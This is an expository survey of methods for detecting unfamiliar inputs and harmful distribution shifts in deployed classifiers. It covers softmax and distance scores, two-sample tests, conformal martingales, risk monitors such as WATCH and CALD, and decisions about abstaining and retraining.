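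Two artificial datasets show that a larger sample would not fully solve the problem. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from the familiar ones and from the boundary between categories. The classifier is more confident about them than about familiar points, so softmax has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points. Softmax has an AUROC of 1 there, and distance has 0.325.

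The same thing happens with real images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods on medical images from 14 datasets. Their classifiers identify dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table lists the average AUROCs from this study beside those from Zhang and colleagues. ViM combines the energy with a measure of how far an input's features deviate from the directions in which familiar features vary.

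| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Medical, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

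The method that ranked first on medical images was no better than chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Its score of 0.96 is also inflated, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the methods on other images from the near-OOD test datasets, which contained the same kinds of novelty as the test images. They add that this method mostly detects covariate shift. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when they came from another species and another scanner, but did much worse on a different human cancer imaged with the original scanner.

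Output scores did badly on medical images because the classifiers often gave higher confidence to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. When the instrument classifier labelled images "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on robotic instruments from another collection. Apparently "grasper" had become its default label for anything that didn't clearly belong to another class.

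### Better classifiers

Improving the classifier itself may help more than changing the score. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on some categories from standard image collections and tested them on the rest. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and open-set AUROC was 0.95, probably partly because easy collections are easy in both respects. But the two were also correlated among different networks trained on ImageNet, at 0.88 for new categories close to the training ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within a single family of networks, the correlation was almost perfect.

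They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images and slightly softened labels. The classifier beat the best previous results on four of six standard open-set tests when they used its maximum logit as the score. A plausible explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to have better-calibrated confidence, so low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong.

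Higher accuracy doesn't always improve OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues found that two vision transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet detected OOD inputs no better than an older network with 76%. They suspect that the detection scores suit the older design. Broad pre-training helped in their tests too.

### Catching novelty and catching errors

All these comparisons score a detector on how well it recognises where an image came from. Guérin and colleagues would instead score it on how well it catches the model's errors. Dario and colleagues call this an important refinement, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts it.

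Which score looks best depends on the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 settings and got different rankings for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for detecting errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found the reason in one case. On the same images, the maximum logit did 0.7 points better than softmax at detecting new categories but 2.8 points worse at detecting errors. The two scores ranked the new categories almost identically. The maximum logit did better on novelty because it ranked misclassified familiar images as more familiar, which also made those errors harder to detect.

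*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest comparison of this kind, covering ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known categories and entirely new categories. It uses the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier answers four questions and gets only the third most confident answer wrong. Accepting one, two, three or all four answers gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the average would have been 0.06. Making fewer errors overall also lowers the score.

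No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range. On ordinary test photographs from wildlife cameras, the average error rate was 6.2% with softmax and 9.0% with the maximum logit. Scores designed for OOD detection did better mainly on images far removed from the task. When a house-number classifier also received CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error rate was 5.2% with the maximum logit and 5.5% with softmax.

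Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding puts softmax at a disadvantage in many published comparisons. Very confident classifiers produce probabilities so close to one that a computer stores them as exactly one, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit.

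Novelty detection is still the right goal for someone who wants to collect examples of new categories, or who has no classifier whose errors could be counted. Someone who wants to catch errors can improve the detector slightly by fitting it without the training images that the classifier got wrong, so that it doesn't learn to treat them as safe. When Guérin and colleagues did this, the share of errors caught by one simple detector rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

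### A checklist for a claimed detector

1. Decide whether the alarm should signal new categories, changed conditions or wrong answers, and check that the published figure measures that.
2. Compare the detector with the maximum softmax probability on the same network, at 64-bit precision.
3. Ask for separate results on near-OOD inputs from your own field.
4. Find out which unfamiliar examples the developers used for training or tuning, and discount results on anything similar.
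5. Look through a sample of the "unfamiliar" test inputs for familiar ones.
6. Feed in familiar cases from a new camera or site, and count how many correct answers the detector rejects.
7. Work out how many true and false alarms to expect per day, and what checking them will cost.
8. Ask how many calibration examples set the threshold and when someone collected them. If the threshold updates itself, ask what keeps novel inputs out of the calibration data.

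## Monitoring a stream of data for harmful change

A monitor can detect a change that may not show in any single input by comparing a batch of recent inputs with older ones. For example, a rise in melanoma cases at the skin clinic would show in the number of melanoma labels. Suppose the classifier normally labels 2% of photographs as melanoma, but gives that label to ten of the next 100. If the 2% rate still held, only about one in 30,000 batches of 100 would contain ten or more melanoma labels.

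### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ as much as the old and new data do. Statisticians have long had good tests for single numbers such as blood pressure, but a photograph consists of thousands of numbers. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several ways to test images.

One is a kernel test, which measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs. Theirs is

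k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The scale σ is the median distance between inputs in the pooled data. The discrepancy is

MMD² = (average k among old inputs) + (average k among new inputs) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new input).

Suppose the old inputs are 0 and 1 and the new ones are 3 and 4, so σ is 2.5. The similarity is 0.67 within each pair and averages 0.06 between the pairs, which gives an MMD² of 1.21. A permutation test checks whether this is unusually large by shuffling the labels "old" and "new". The other two ways to split these four numbers into pairs give −0.72 and −0.49. The p-value is the share of all three splits with an MMD² at least as large as the real one. Here it is one in three, so four inputs are far too few to show a change.

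Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the rest for testing. If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can't do better than guessing, so an accuracy significantly different from 50% is evidence of a change. The method needs a lot of data. An accuracy of 60% on 100 test inputs has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the same accuracy on 1,000 inputs would be very strong evidence of a change.

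The operator can also run both samples through the classifier already in use and compare its softmax outputs. With ten categories, this takes ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, one for each category, and each measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, Rabanser and colleagues divide the allowed false-alarm rate of 5% by ten and raise the alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%. This is called the Bonferroni correction. Lipton and other colleagues had already shown that the classifier's outputs are enough to detect label shift, provided that different mixes of labels always produce different mixes of predictions.

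Rabanser and colleagues tried these tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed the test data by adding noise to the images, rotating, moving and enlarging them, removing images of one category, and applying an attack designed to fool the classifier. Depending on the experiment, the change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The table shows the share of these changes that each test detected, by number of new images available.

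| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen labels only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Kernel test on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

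The softmax outputs did best overall, even though the theory behind them covers only label shift and most of these changes were of other kinds. They are also convenient, because the operator already has them. But the size of the change mattered more than the choice of test. With 100 images, the softmax test found 82% of large changes and only 14% of small ones. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the test found it 25% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single outliers might suit such cases better.

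The tests also found an unintended difference between the training and test sets that MNIST comes with. The images were supposedly divided at random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of about 3 in ten billion. This difference did not harm the classifier, and neither did a change in another collection, in which the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other.

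With enough data, a two-sample test will detect even trivial differences. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to the business. To find out whether a change does harm, Rabanser and colleagues rank the new inputs by how confidently the old-versus-new classifier classifies them as new. A person then labels the top few, and the operator checks how many of them the original model got right. In their experiments, this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Because the method checks the most altered inputs, it can overstate the damage when most of the stream has hardly changed.

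### Why repeating a test causes false alarms

Operators usually want to check the stream every day, but repeating a test raises the overall chance of a false alarm. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs on a fresh batch every day and the data never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, within two weeks and 95% within 60 days.

When each test uses all the data collected so far instead of a fresh batch, successive tests overlap, so false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and computed a standard lower bound on that rate, with a 10% chance of error. When they computed the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance, it was too high in about 10% of runs, as intended. When they recomputed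 it as the flips came in, the share of runs where it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%.

The operator could divide the allowance among all future tests. If the i-th test gets a share proportional to 1/i², the shares of a 5% allowance add up to 5% however long the monitoring lasts. But the tenth test then needs a p-value of 0.03% or less to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections control false alarms but make the bounds much looser than necessary, because they ignore the overlap between tests.

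### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and other statisticians developed, avoid this problem with a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the conformal p-value of each new input. The p-value is low when the input looks unusual compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they are also independent as long as each input joins the comparison set after it is tested and ties are broken at random.

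At each step, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + e(p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses e before seeing p. Setting e = −1 is a bet on low p-values, e = 1 is a bet on high ones, and e = 0 is no bet. The game is fair when nothing has changed, because p then averages 0.5 and the multiplier averages 1.

Suppose the gambler always chooses e = −1 and every p-value is 0.05. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 − (0.05 − 0.5) = 1.45. The wealth is 2.10 after two steps, 6.4 after five, 86 after 12 and 125 after 13. A single p-value of 0.05 would be weak evidence of change, since one familiar input in 20 gets a value that low. A p-value of 0.95 would multiply the wealth by 0.55.

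The evidence can also build up from much weaker signs. If the new p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, none of them is unusual on its own, but the same bet typically brings the wealth to 100 after about 64 inputs.

The operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen level c. Ville's inequality limits how often this can be a mistake. If M_t is the wealth after t steps and M₀ the starting amount, then in a fair game

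P(M_t / M₀ ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c.

With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every input forever. To see why, imagine the gambler stops on reaching 100. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average if the gambler can't go into debt, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 1% of gamblers stopped with 100, the average would exceed 1.

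Betting on a change before it has happened is expensive. A gambler who always chooses e = −1 will typically have less than a billionth of the original stake left after 500 familiar inputs. If the p-values then dropped to 0.05, reaching 100 would take about 74 steps instead of 13. Practical versions spread the money over several bets and move it around as p-values arrive. An operator can also add up the evidence from every possible starting point, a method called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The alarm then goes off when

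M_t/M₀ + M_t/M₁ + … + M_t/M_{t−1} ≥ c.

This responds faster to late changes but gives a weaker guarantee. False alarms will eventually happen, though the first takes at least c steps on average.

### Harmful and benign changes

A test martingale responds to any departure from the earlier pattern, including changes that don't affect the model's accuracy or that improve it. If the classifier rarely makes mistakes on melanoma, for example, a rise in melanoma cases could lower its overall error rate.

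Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with an artificial classifier for two overlapping classes. The share of the second class rose slowly from 10% to 45% in one simulation, which did no serious harm, and from 50% to 85% in another, which caused serious harm. The martingales behaved much alike in both, although their scores used the true labels and reflected the classifier's mistakes. They also missed a harmful shift that happened before monitoring began, because the stream did not change after that. Even when a change raises a martingale's wealth, the wealth can fall again as data from after the change come to dominate the comparison set.

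Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the risk is the error rate. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before deployment, measure the loss on labelled examples from the original (source) distribution, and compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable.
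3. As true labels arrive for new inputs, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the average risk since deployment.
4. Raise the alarm when L_t > U + ε.

In their simulations, 1,000 source examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With that margin, if the measured error were 10% and the tolerance five points, the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed 17.5%.

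The lower bound L_t has to hold at all times at once, which Podkopaev and Ramdas achieve with martingales similar to the gambler's wealth. If L_t has a probability δ_T of ever being too high, and U has a probability δ_S of being too low, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This is because, when the true increase in risk is within the tolerance ε, L_t can exceed U + ε only if L_t is above the true current risk or U is below the true source risk. The guarantee requires losses with a known maximum, but it holds for any kind of shift, even if the data keep drifting.

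Because the rule uses the average since deployment, a long good period can hide later harm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% only after another 333 inputs, and the lower bound passes it even later. Starting a new test at every step fixes this, but it requires more computation, and the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms.

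In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean MNIST digits, fed it altered ones in batches of 50, and tolerated a 10-point increase in error. Moving the digits sideways consistently triggered the alarm, though a person would probably consider that the mildest change. Blurring them or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger it. In a second experiment, the model gave each CIFAR-10 image a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and a five-point drop in that rate was tolerated. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently caused a larger drop.

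### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a monitor that first tries to correct for a change in the inputs and raises the alarm only if the correction fails, so a change it can correct for does not count as harmful.

They illustrate it with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, who were well represented in the training data and are easier to predict, no one needs an alarm. An ordinary martingale may still raise one, because the model's errors are now unusually small and the p-values unusually high. WATCH compares the new patients mainly with similar patients in the calibration set. It gives each calibration example a weight proportional to

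w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among old inputs),

and estimates this ratio with a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. The p-value then counts weights instead of examples.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 older patients and 20 young ones, and all new patients are young. The model's error for one new patient is smaller than its error for 70 of the older patients and 10 of the young ones. The ordinary p-value is 81/101, or 0.80. Giving the older patients zero weight and the young ones equal weight changes the p-value to 11/21, or 0.52, so the patient no longer looks unusual.

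WATCH also runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When it rises past a set level, the main martingale begins to adapt its weights. Together, the two martingales help identify the cause of a change.

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, successfully corrected |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
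| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The second diagnosis is the least certain. If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, both martingales will rise, and WATCH will diagnose a change in the inputs alone. A poor estimate of the density ratio can also trigger the main martingale.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on survey data about medical spending, with a benign change in the inputs after the 500th case. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10, the weighted martingale stayed below the alarm level when the researchers slightly brightened fewer than half the images, and crossed it when they strongly brightened 70% of them.

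For concept shift, they compared the detection delay with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, at a false-alarm rate of 1% and a tolerance of zero. The table gives the average number of inputs before the alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, but the weighting was not the reason, because an ordinary martingale did equally well. The advantage shrank when both methods could restart. On the bicycle data, WATCH then took 156 inputs and the restarting version of the test took 154. Part of the speed advantage arises because a martingale can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has to establish that the average loss has risen.

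The weighted p-values in *WATCH* are independent only if the shift does not depend on the order of earlier inputs, though it can depend on which inputs they were. Early versions of the paper left out this condition, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. Their experiments and practical claims still hold because the covariate shift they test for meets the condition.

### What a monitor without labels must miss

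The risk monitor and WATCH both need the true labels of new inputs, which can take a long time to arrive. According to Solozobov, a bank may learn only after 30 to 180 days whether a payment was fraudulent, and a lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a loan was good.

A monitor without labels can't reliably detect every harmful change, however clever it is. Let T be any statistic it computes from the new inputs X₁, …, X_n. This could be a kernel discrepancy, the average softmax confidence, or the disagreement between two networks. Now suppose that the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes, while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Then:

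1. The new inputs X₁, …, X_n have the same joint distribution as before.
2. T depends only on these inputs, the existing model and perhaps some random numbers, so T also has the same distribution as before.
3. The probability that T falls in the range that triggers the alarm is therefore the same as before.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect such a change exactly 5% of the time. More data or a better statistic can't help. If two labels swapped meanings overnight, a classifier's error rate could go from 5% to 95% with no effect on the monitor. (The argument assumes that labels don't influence later inputs. If bad loans changed who applied for the next ones, the inputs would eventually change too.)

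Solozobov illustrated this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Changing the loan outcomes but not the applicants' data left all four of the monitor's measures exactly the same in every period. This follows from the design, since the monitor received identical inputs both times. When Solozobov changed the applicants' data, the measures responded in the same way whether or not the outcomes had also changed.

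*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same limit in the moderation of toxic comments. Harmful language can change while comments overall stay much the same, so the method tracks several quantities besides the overall text, including the model's uncertainty, the rate of attacks on people's identity, and the share of comments that are toxic but that the model misses. The experiments used true labels to measure this share, but a live system would have to wait for human reviews or use a substitute, such as disagreement between models.

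### Predicted errors and forced disagreement

Monitors without labels can still be useful if harmful changes usually leave some trace in the inputs. They differ in what trace they assume.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, then monitor the estimates in place of the real errors. The false-alarm guarantee depends on how well calibrated the models are. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to check, and that methods without labels usually need many inputs before they detect anything. The error estimator also learned from old data, so it may fail on the same new inputs as the model it monitors.

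Other monitors test how easily a model can be adjusted to disagree with its original predictions on new data while still giving the right answers on familiar data. These two aims conflict on familiar inputs, so disagreement is easier to produce on unfamiliar ones, as it is between the networks in an ensemble. D3M, a method that Nguyen and others published in 2025, uses this idea in a three-stage test with guarantees on both false alarms and missed detections. The test assumes that a model is more likely to be wrong where such disagreement is easier to produce.

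Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt the idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which make predictions from tables of data. A PFN learns in advance from millions of artificial tables. It then takes a labelled table and some new rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. The monitor, called CALD, works in five steps:

1. Set aside some familiar rows with known labels, called the anchor.
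2. Take a batch of new rows and record the PFN's predictions for them.
3. Briefly train the last part of the network to predict the anchor's labels correctly and to contradict its own predictions for the new rows.
4. Record the loss on the anchor, and restore the network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with familiar batches in place of the new one. Raise the alarm if the new batch gave an unusually low anchor loss.

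A low loss is the warning sign because it means the network could change its predictions on the new rows without getting worse on the anchor. If the threshold is set at the lowest 5% of losses from K familiar batches, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% for the 50 batches used in the experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts.

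| Monitor | Harmful batches flagged | Benign batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| Kernel test | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |

The kernel test caught nearly all harmful batches mostly because it flagged nearly every batch. CALD with TabICL had the best balance, but its lead over the simple softmax score was modest, and it flagged every batch from two of the benign datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose the training speed in step 3 using known shifted data, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover these figures. A fixed speed gave similar average results.

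No monitor that works without labels can separate harmful from benign shifts perfectly. Accuracy falls when more inputs come from the regions where the model makes mistakes. Without labels, the monitor can't identify those regions, so it also responds when inputs shift among the regions where the model is right. Concept shift is outside CALD's scope.

### Separating new customers from broken data

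A change in the inputs may also come from a fault in the software that records them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If customers listen less, more of them will cancel. But if the software fails to match customers with their listening records, it may enter zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The model's inputs can look identical in both cases.

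Standard methods estimate a model's current performance from old labelled data, but each assumes a single cause of change in the data. Reweighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, which is right if the customers have changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and carries over the old labels, which is right if only the way the data is recorded has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cancellations against falsely predicted ones.

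| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both things happened, the two methods did worse than simply assuming that the model performed as before.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce each cause separately on the old data. If the software's logs show that half of the current records failed to match, they blank out the same information for a random half of the old customers. They then reweight the old customers to resemble the current ones, using only columns that the fault didn't touch, and run the model. Because they know the old labels, they can use the results to estimate current performance. They run the test again without the fault to see how much a repair would help. A large fault in an unimportant column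 may be harmless.

In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The method assumes that the operator has already identified the fault, that the old data include customers like the current ones, and that customers who match on the unaffected columns still behave as they used to. If a rival service opened and made listeners with the same habits more likely to cancel, the estimate would be wrong.

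### Adding a few labels

Only current labels can reveal a pure concept shift, but the operator may not need many. Zhang and colleagues combine a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one. A second model supplies machine labels for both, and the estimated risk is

(average loss on the unlabelled inputs, judged by machine labels) + (average loss on the labelled inputs, judged by true labels) − (average loss on the labelled inputs, judged by machine labels).

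Suppose the monitored classifier disagrees with the machine labels on 12% of the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, it disagrees with the machine labels 10% of the time and with the true labels 16% of the time, a difference of six points. Adding those six points to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 18%.

This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the machine labels are. If the machine labels are good, it also varies less than an estimate from the labelled inputs alone, so the lower confidence bound can be tighter. In practice, Zhang and colleagues multiply the two machine-label terms by a number they adjust using earlier data, so poor machine labels count for less. They then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, with the same kind of guarantee.

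One test ran the monitor on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 when the monitor used only the labelled images. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a small language model began receiving questions that it couldn't answer. Its risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with machine labels and 530 without them.

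Machine labels shortened the delay by about a fifth for the images and an eighth for the questions. A stronger labelling model helped more. In the language test, the average alarm came at step 509 with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

The labelled inputs have to be a random sample of the current inputs. A clinic that asks a dermatologist to label only the photographs the classifier is unsure about would get a biased estimate, and it would have no labels for the cases in which the classifier is confidently wrong.

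## Acting on an alarm

An alarm gives the operator a reason to distrust the model but not a better answer. The operator can withhold the model's answers, retrain it, teach it new categories, or correct its assumptions about how the world behaves. Each of these responses changes more of the model than the one before, and the later ones require knowing more about what went wrong.

### Handing over to a person

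A model that abstains declines to answer some inputs, but the model itself doesn't change. Its coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. Lower coverage usually means a lower error rate, because the model abstains first on the inputs it is least confident about. For example, the skin classifier might receive 1,000 familiar photographs and pass the ones it declines to a dermatologist.

| Coverage | Classifier's errors | Error rate among its answers | Photographs handed over | Dermatologist's errors | Total errors |
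|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 95% | 50 | 5.3% | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 200 | 30 | 50 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 48 | 53 |

Cutting coverage from 80% to 50% makes the classifier look better but raises the total number of errors. The dermatologist makes 18 mistakes on the extra 300 photographs, where the classifier would have made 15. Chow's rule can allow for this if the cost of abstaining includes the dermatologist's expected mistakes as well as the fee.

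The dermatologist may also be unsure, especially about the hardest 50 photographs, and gets 15 of those wrong. A dermatologist who had to choose one of the classifier's 26 conditions would have the same problem as the network that has to call an airplane a cat or a dog. A biopsy or a second opinion may help, and the clinic can use the same comparison of costs to decide whether to pay for one. Once no further test is worth paying for, someone has to choose the action that would do the least harm given the diagnoses still possible. Waiting is sometimes an option, but an aircraft about to land must either continue or climb away, and both carry risks.

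The table applies only to familiar photographs. If a new camera made the classifier decline 60% of its inputs, the dermatologist would have 600 cases instead of 200, and the classifier might also make more errors on the photographs it still classified. Abstaining therefore suits occasional odd inputs better than a lasting change.

### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining takes money and staff time, and the new model may have new faults. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when

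P(shift) > (cost of retraining unnecessarily) / (cost of keeping an outdated model).

If those costs are $2,000 and $10,000, the operator should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. A p-value is not that probability, so the operator also has to judge how likely a shift was before the alarm. For example, a shift is more likely just after a price change or a product launch.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use conformal test martingales to decide whether to retrain a model. In one experiment, they trained models to predict quality ratings for white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. The alarm went off when a martingale's wealth reached 100 times its starting value. The median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network and 156 for a support vector model. These martingales used the signed prediction error. When they used only the size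 of the error, the delays rose to 88 and 720.

A score based on the distance to the nearest training wine, without the ratings, needed only 29 red wines. But it would also respond to harmless changes in the inputs. Vovk and colleagues point out that a model that copes with such a change doesn't need retraining.

One way to decide when to retrain is to split the training data into three parts, train a model on each pair of parts, and run a martingale for each model. Retraining starts when two of the three martingales have reached 100. If the data distribution has not changed, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The expected number that do is then at most 0.03, so the chance that two or more do is at most 1.5%.

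A martingale loses wealth while the data stay the same, so a second test is needed to detect later changes. One version raises an alarm when the Shiryaev–Roberts sum reaches the number of inputs the model is intended to last, such as a million. In simulations with unchanging data, the alarm came after 1.1 million inputs on average, but in a quarter of the runs it came before 320,000. For operators who need to plan ahead, Vovk and colleagues propose a fixed retraining date that is brought forward only on strong evidence, with at most a 3% chance of doing so by mistake.

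Neither schedule accounts for the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does, by forecasting how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be in future periods. The method fits a simple regression to the performance of earlier models as they aged, and retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower that way. The table compares it with a standard shift detector on electricity price data. In the high-cost case, retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong, and in the low-cost case, 10%.

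| Method | Retrainings, expensive case | Total cost | Retrainings, cheap case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecasting | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector retrained equally often in both cases, which was too often when retraining was expensive and too seldom when it was cheap.

The operator must also decide which data to retrain on. Vovk and colleagues leave this question open, but they suggest running a martingale backwards from the newest data until it detects a change, which would show how far back the current conditions extend.

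### Detectors that poison themselves

Labels often arrive late, so some detectors update themselves on incoming unlabelled inputs. One kind keeps a bank of familiar examples and adds the most familiar-looking inputs from each batch. If a few novel inputs get into the bank, similar ones will look more familiar later, and the detector will gradually add them to the bank instead of flagging them.

Another kind of detector keeps a bank of unfamiliar examples and adds the strangest-looking fraction of each batch to it. When a batch contains nothing novel, that fraction consists of ordinary inputs. Other ordinary inputs then start to look unfamiliar because they resemble the ones in the bank.

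Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works out when such mistakes get out of control. Let ρ be the share of the bank that doesn't belong there. The probability that the next addition is also wrong is approximately

q(ρ) = a + bρ,

where a is the error rate with a clean bank and b measures how strongly old mistakes lead to new ones. The bank settles where q(ρ) = ρ, which gives

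ρ* = a/(1 − b), if a < 1 − b.

If a is at least 1 − b, the bank eventually contains only wrong examples. For instance, when b is 0.95, an a of 0.01 eventually makes 20% of the bank wrong, and an a of 0.05 makes all of it wrong. If b is 1 or more, any a above zero eventually fills the bank with wrong examples.

Balachandran measured these quantities in 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and documents. The slope b was always between 0.93 and 0.96. The banks still collapsed because a was about 0.05, which is large enough to cause collapse when b is so close to 1. Balachandran attributes the high slope to the rule of adding a fixed fraction of every batch.

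The damage was worst when novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, since most batches then contained none. In bursty streams with at most 10% novel inputs, more than 90% of the "unfamiliar" bank consisted of familiar inputs. The average AUROC fell by 0.16, and by 0.11 in a repeat with new random seeds. Detectors with a bank of familiar examples lost only about 0.03, so mistaking novel inputs for familiar ones did much less harm in these tests than the reverse.

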